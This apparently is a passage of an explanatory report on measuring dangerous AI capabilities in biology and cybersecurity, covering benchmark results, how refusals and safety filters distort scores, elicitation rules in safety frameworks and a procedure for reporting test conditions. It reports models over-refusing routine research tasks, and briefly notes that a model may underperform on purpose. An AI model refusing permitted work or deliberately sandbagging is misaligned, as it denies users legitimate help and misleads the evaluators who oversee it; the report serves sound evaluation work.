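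The human experts had a PhD in biology or equivalent experience, at least a year of relevant laboratory work and at least two years of programming in Python. They had up to five hours for each task and could not use AI. Twelve completed the first task and nine the second. The scores below run from 0 to 1, give partial credit and leave out refusals:

| | Fragment design | Refused | Robot program | Refused |
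|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 58% | 0.90 | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.94 | 0% | 1.00 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.91 | 28% | 0.73 | 10% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.75 | 1% | 0.73 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.70 | 50% | 1.00 | 0% |
| Human experts | 0.33 | – | 0.20 | – |

The models appear far ahead of people with doctorates, but much of the gap may come from programming. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can largely complete these tasks by writing code. The test required a Python script, whereas a biologist would normally design the fragments by hand or with a dedicated program. SecureBio, which led the work, reports in its summary, *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, that models outpaced the experts most consistently in coding.

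The average of 0.33 is also misleading. That average and the percentiles that Liu and colleagues report for each model imply that about seven of the twelve experts scored close to zero, four scored about 0.75 and one got full marks. The median expert scored almost nothing, so beating that person is weak evidence of a model's ability. A trained biologist who scored zero probably wrote a program that didn't work, rather than not knowing a routine method. Liu and colleagues corrected simple syntax errors before scoring, but not faulty logic, and they found mistakes in both programming and biology.

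The experts also worked from an earlier version of the instructions, which gave more guidance on method than the agents' version and described a slightly different set-up for the robot task.

ABC-Bench is good evidence that agents can do these two jobs at a computer, but much weaker evidence that they know more biology than the experts. For some threats, the ability to do the jobs is what matters, because an agent that programs well could supply exactly the skill a person lacks. To test whether agents know more biology, the experts would need their usual software, and the agents would need a version of the benchmark without code.

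In a follow-up in a real laboratory, OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote programs for a robot while a human assistant ran them and passed back any error messages. The model usually fixed each error in one attempt, and all three experiments produced the intended DNA. Its success rate was higher than in the simulated version of the task, where it had a simulator but didn't always use it to check its work thoroughly. Results can therefore depend heavily on how a model uses a tool, and offering the tool is not always enough to find out what the model can do with it. A person with a real robot would paste error messages back to the model, so a fair test should do the same.

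### Refusals are a separate outcome

Suppose a model is given 100 questions, refuses 50 and answers 45 of the rest correctly. It scores 45% if refusals count as failures and 90% if the evaluator excludes them. Neither score reliably measures the model's ability, because it could have scored anywhere from 45% to 95% if it had attempted every question. The 90% score would be accurate only if the model would have done equally well on the questions it refused, which is doubtful because refusals aren't random.

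The way a benchmark scores refusals can change which model comes first. *BioSecBench-Function*, by Wang, Xu and colleagues, gave agents experimental data on viruses, bacteria and toxins and asked what the data showed about their function. With refusals excluded, Claude Opus 5 in the Claude Code scaffold came first with 50.3%. With refusals counted as failures, Grok 4.6 in the Grok Build scaffold came first with 44.1%, and Opus 5 dropped to 42.3%.

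Opus 5 refused 17% of its attempts, while Grok 4.6 refused only 0.6%. Without refusals, Opus 5 could have scored anywhere from 42% to 59%, and Grok between 44% and 45%. Opus 5 would have overtaken Grok if it had got about one in eight of its refused attempts right, so it is probably the more capable of the two on these tasks.

Wang and colleagues prefer to leave refusals out of the score, since a model can show its ability only on questions it attempts, and it may be right to refuse some questions. They also give an example of how leaving refusals out can mislead. On questions about how easily a pathogen spreads, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 100% in one scaffold and 58% in another, but in the first scaffold it refused tasks that it attempted and failed in the second.

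In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) measured how often models refuse tasks. They wrote 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 fictional tasks that concealed a biological hazard, usually in an attached file. They ran 16 combinations of model and scaffold three times on each task. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones, probably because the routine tasks contained more alarming words.

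Most of these refusals came from the provider's safety filter, a separate program that can block a request regardless of what the model would have done. For GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks and the model itself declined another 4%. A blocked request provides no evidence about the model's ability, so the model may already have the capability being tested, which could be used if the model later became available without the filter.

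Refusals can lower scores even on ordinary research benchmarks. In a June 2026 rerun of LABBench2, GPT-5.2 with tools got 4 of the 14 cloning questions right (28.6%). Inspect Evals' *LABBench2* page attributes part of that low score to refusals. The model declined about 40% of the questions on biosecurity grounds and got roughly half of the rest right.

Refusal rates are a useful measure of safeguards. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results on a benchmark of requests that a public model should decline. The Beam model refused 62.9% of 249 prompts about catastrophic harm and 67.3% of 149 prompts about legitimate research that someone could exploit. These figures describe how the model treats general users, but a capability test using the same prompts and settings would be missing about two-thirds of its answers.

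An evaluator can find out what triggers refusals by comparing requests that differ in only one respect. *RefusalBench* (2026) does this with sets of three prompts that describe the same task but name biological targets of different risk. Running the same prompts with and without a tool interface would show whether the tools cause refusals, as *Same Biology, Different Scores* suggests they can.

A model may also underperform deliberately, which can look exactly like an honest failure.

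### Rules on elicitation

Elicitation is the work of getting a model's best performance through prompts, tools, reasoning budget or training. If evaluators do less of it than an attacker would, their test will underestimate the risk. The main safety frameworks deal with this in similar ways, but companies revise them often, so evaluators should check which version is in force.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 is the most specific of the company policies. Its tests aim to approximate everything that the adversary in the threat model could get the AI model to do. OpenAI uses the most capable settings, the best available scaffolds and, if necessary, a separate version of the model that rarely refuses. It also considers fine-tuning when it plans to release a model's weights, because anyone with the weights can train the model further.

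Anthropic's 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy provides for testing models without the safety training that could hide a capability. It also accounts for the scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could use. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework includes a commitment to equip models with suitable scaffolding, so that the tests also cover the systems people are likely to build with those models.

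The European Union's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to use state-of-the-art elicitation when they evaluate the most advanced models. They also agree to match both the resources of relevant attackers and the tools and scaffolds of the expected use. These two targets can differ, since an attacker's scaffold may be better or worse than an ordinary customer's.

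METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published guidance on elicitation in 2024. The guidance recommends separating real failures from spurious ones that a little more work could remove, such as refusals or trouble with the format of a tool call. It also recommends a safety margin, since people may find better ways to use a model after the test.

All of this gives evaluators reason to use more tools and better scaffolds. That is sensible when the purpose is to avoid missing a danger, but it makes the second error more likely. A score from the best scaffold is an upper estimate of what someone with only a chatbot subscription could achieve, and evaluators should state this when they report it.

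### Stating the conditions of a test

The UK AI Security Institute's December 2026 report on its hardest cyber range is a good example of how to state test conditions. A cyber range is a simulated computer network where people or AI systems can practise attacks. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over the institute's range without human help in every completed run, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

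The institute also disclosed several conditions that affect what the result means:

| Condition | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|
| Safeguards were off | The result measures the models' capability, while the public products may refuse |
| The network had no active defenders | A company that notices and responds to attacks would be a harder target |
| A set-up error gave the models extra starting access | The result doesn't show that they could have broken in from the normal starting point |
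| The network was hardened and had no deliberately planted weakness | The models had to find their own way through |
| The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168 | Cost would deter few attackers |

The set-up error is the most instructive entry because it makes the result less impressive and readers could not have discovered it themselves. Knowing about it, they can accurately say that, without safeguards and with some extra access, these models could take over a hardened but undefended network. That is still a serious finding, and the institute thinks it supports OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for cyber risk.

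### A procedure

1. **Fix the threat model.** Decide who the actor is, which part of the harmful project they need help with and what level of success would matter. "Can the model help with biology?" is too vague to determine a set of tools.
2. **Choose the tools that the actor would have.** Someone with a chatbot subscription has the product's own search and code interpreter. A skilled programmer also has free specialist software and public scaffolds. A well-funded group could build its own scaffold or fine-tune an open model. Leave out anything made specially for the test, such as a script that solves one of its question types.
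3. **Run the same tasks without tools and with them.** Use the ablation method described earlier. Where the real task would be hazardous, use a harmless stand-in that requires the same skills. If the actor would have specialist software, add a third run with only general tools, to show how much of the method the software supplied.
4. **Separate the refusals.** Count those from the provider's filter and those from the model itself, because the remedies differ. A developer can switch off the filter, but a model that declines by itself may need a version trained not to.
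5. **Inspect the failures.** Read a random sample of transcripts from each run and sort the errors into kinds, such as copying, method and misuse of a tool. Check some successes too, in case the model found the answers online.
6. **Word the claim.** Name the system, the tools, the tasks and the conditions, and don't extend the result to an actor who would have different help.

The table below shows invented results for a test with 100 harmless sequence tasks and five attempts at each. The actor is a science graduate with a commercial subscription.

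| | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Model, version and date | Model X, version 2, October 2026 | Same |
| Tools | None | Python interpreter, no internet |
| Reasoning budget | 10,000 tokens | Same |
| Safeguards | Provider's filter on | Same |
| Attempts | 500 | 500 |
| Correct | 180 | 330 |
| Wrong | 265 | 60 |
| Refused by the filter | 20 | 20 |
| Refused by the model | 30 | 80 |
| Technical failures | 5 | 10 |
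| Correct, share of all attempts | 36% | 66% |
| Correct, share of answered attempts | 40% | 85% |
| Possible range without refusals | 36–46% | 66–86% |
| Answered attempts with a tool call | – | 370 of 390 |
| Wrong answers due to copying | 212 | 12 |
| Wrong answers due to method | 53 | 48 |

The row on tool calls is there because a model can have a tool available and never use it. Jarmak therefore considers it inadequate to record only whether a tool was enabled.

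In this example, tools raised the score by 30 percentage points, but refusals make that figure uncertain. The model itself declined 80 attempts with tools and 30 without them. Depending on how it would have done on all the refused attempts, the gain from tools could be anywhere from 20 points (66 minus 46) to 50 (86 minus 36). An evaluator who left out refusals would report a gain of 44 points without showing this uncertainty.

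The last two rows show that copying errors almost disappeared once the model could run code, but errors of method hardly changed. Its main remaining weakness is choosing the right procedure, so specialist software that supplied the procedure might raise the score again, though this table alone can't show whether it would.

A suitable claim would be: "With a Python interpreter, version 2 of Model X completed 66% of these stand-in tasks and refused another 20%. Its ability under these conditions may be as high as 86%." The results don't support the claim that the model "has a 66% chance of helping an attacker succeed", because the tasks cover one part of a project and nobody tested whether a science graduate could use the answers. Testing that would require a trial in which some participants have the system and others don't.

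### Why keep the test without tools

If the actor would have tools, the score with tools bears most directly on present risk. The score without tools still helps explain where the capability comes from. Suppose two systems both complete 66% of the tasks with tools, but without tools one completes 60% and the other 10%. Removing the code interpreter would make little difference to the first system. It might be an effective safeguard for the second, at least until users connected their own interpreter.

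Testing without tools can also reveal differences between models that score similarly with tools. In the Bioinfoysis results, GPT-5.5 led GLM-5.2 by 30 percentage points without the scaffold but by less than 6 with it. Part of the larger gap may come from skill with exact strings, which matters little once a program does the work, but part may come from knowledge or judgement that a harder task would require. Sorting the failures by type helps to separate these causes.

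To forecast capabilities, evaluators need scores both with and without tools for each new model. If scores rise only with tools, the progress may come from better scaffolds or better use of them, and an older model might also improve with the same scaffold. If scores also rise without tools, the new model can do more by itself and will keep that ability in future scaffolds. Having both sets of scores is particularly important for open models, because developers can't withdraw weights that people have already downloaded, and the tools around them continue to improve.

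A model's score without tools can't simply replace its score with tools. GPT-5.2 ranked fourth of five on LABBench2 without tools and first with tools and high reasoning effort, so the ranking without tools would have poorly predicted the ranking of the stronger systems. Instead of running every combination, an evaluator can test a few models both ways and check how well the score without tools predicts the score with them before relying on it for the rest.
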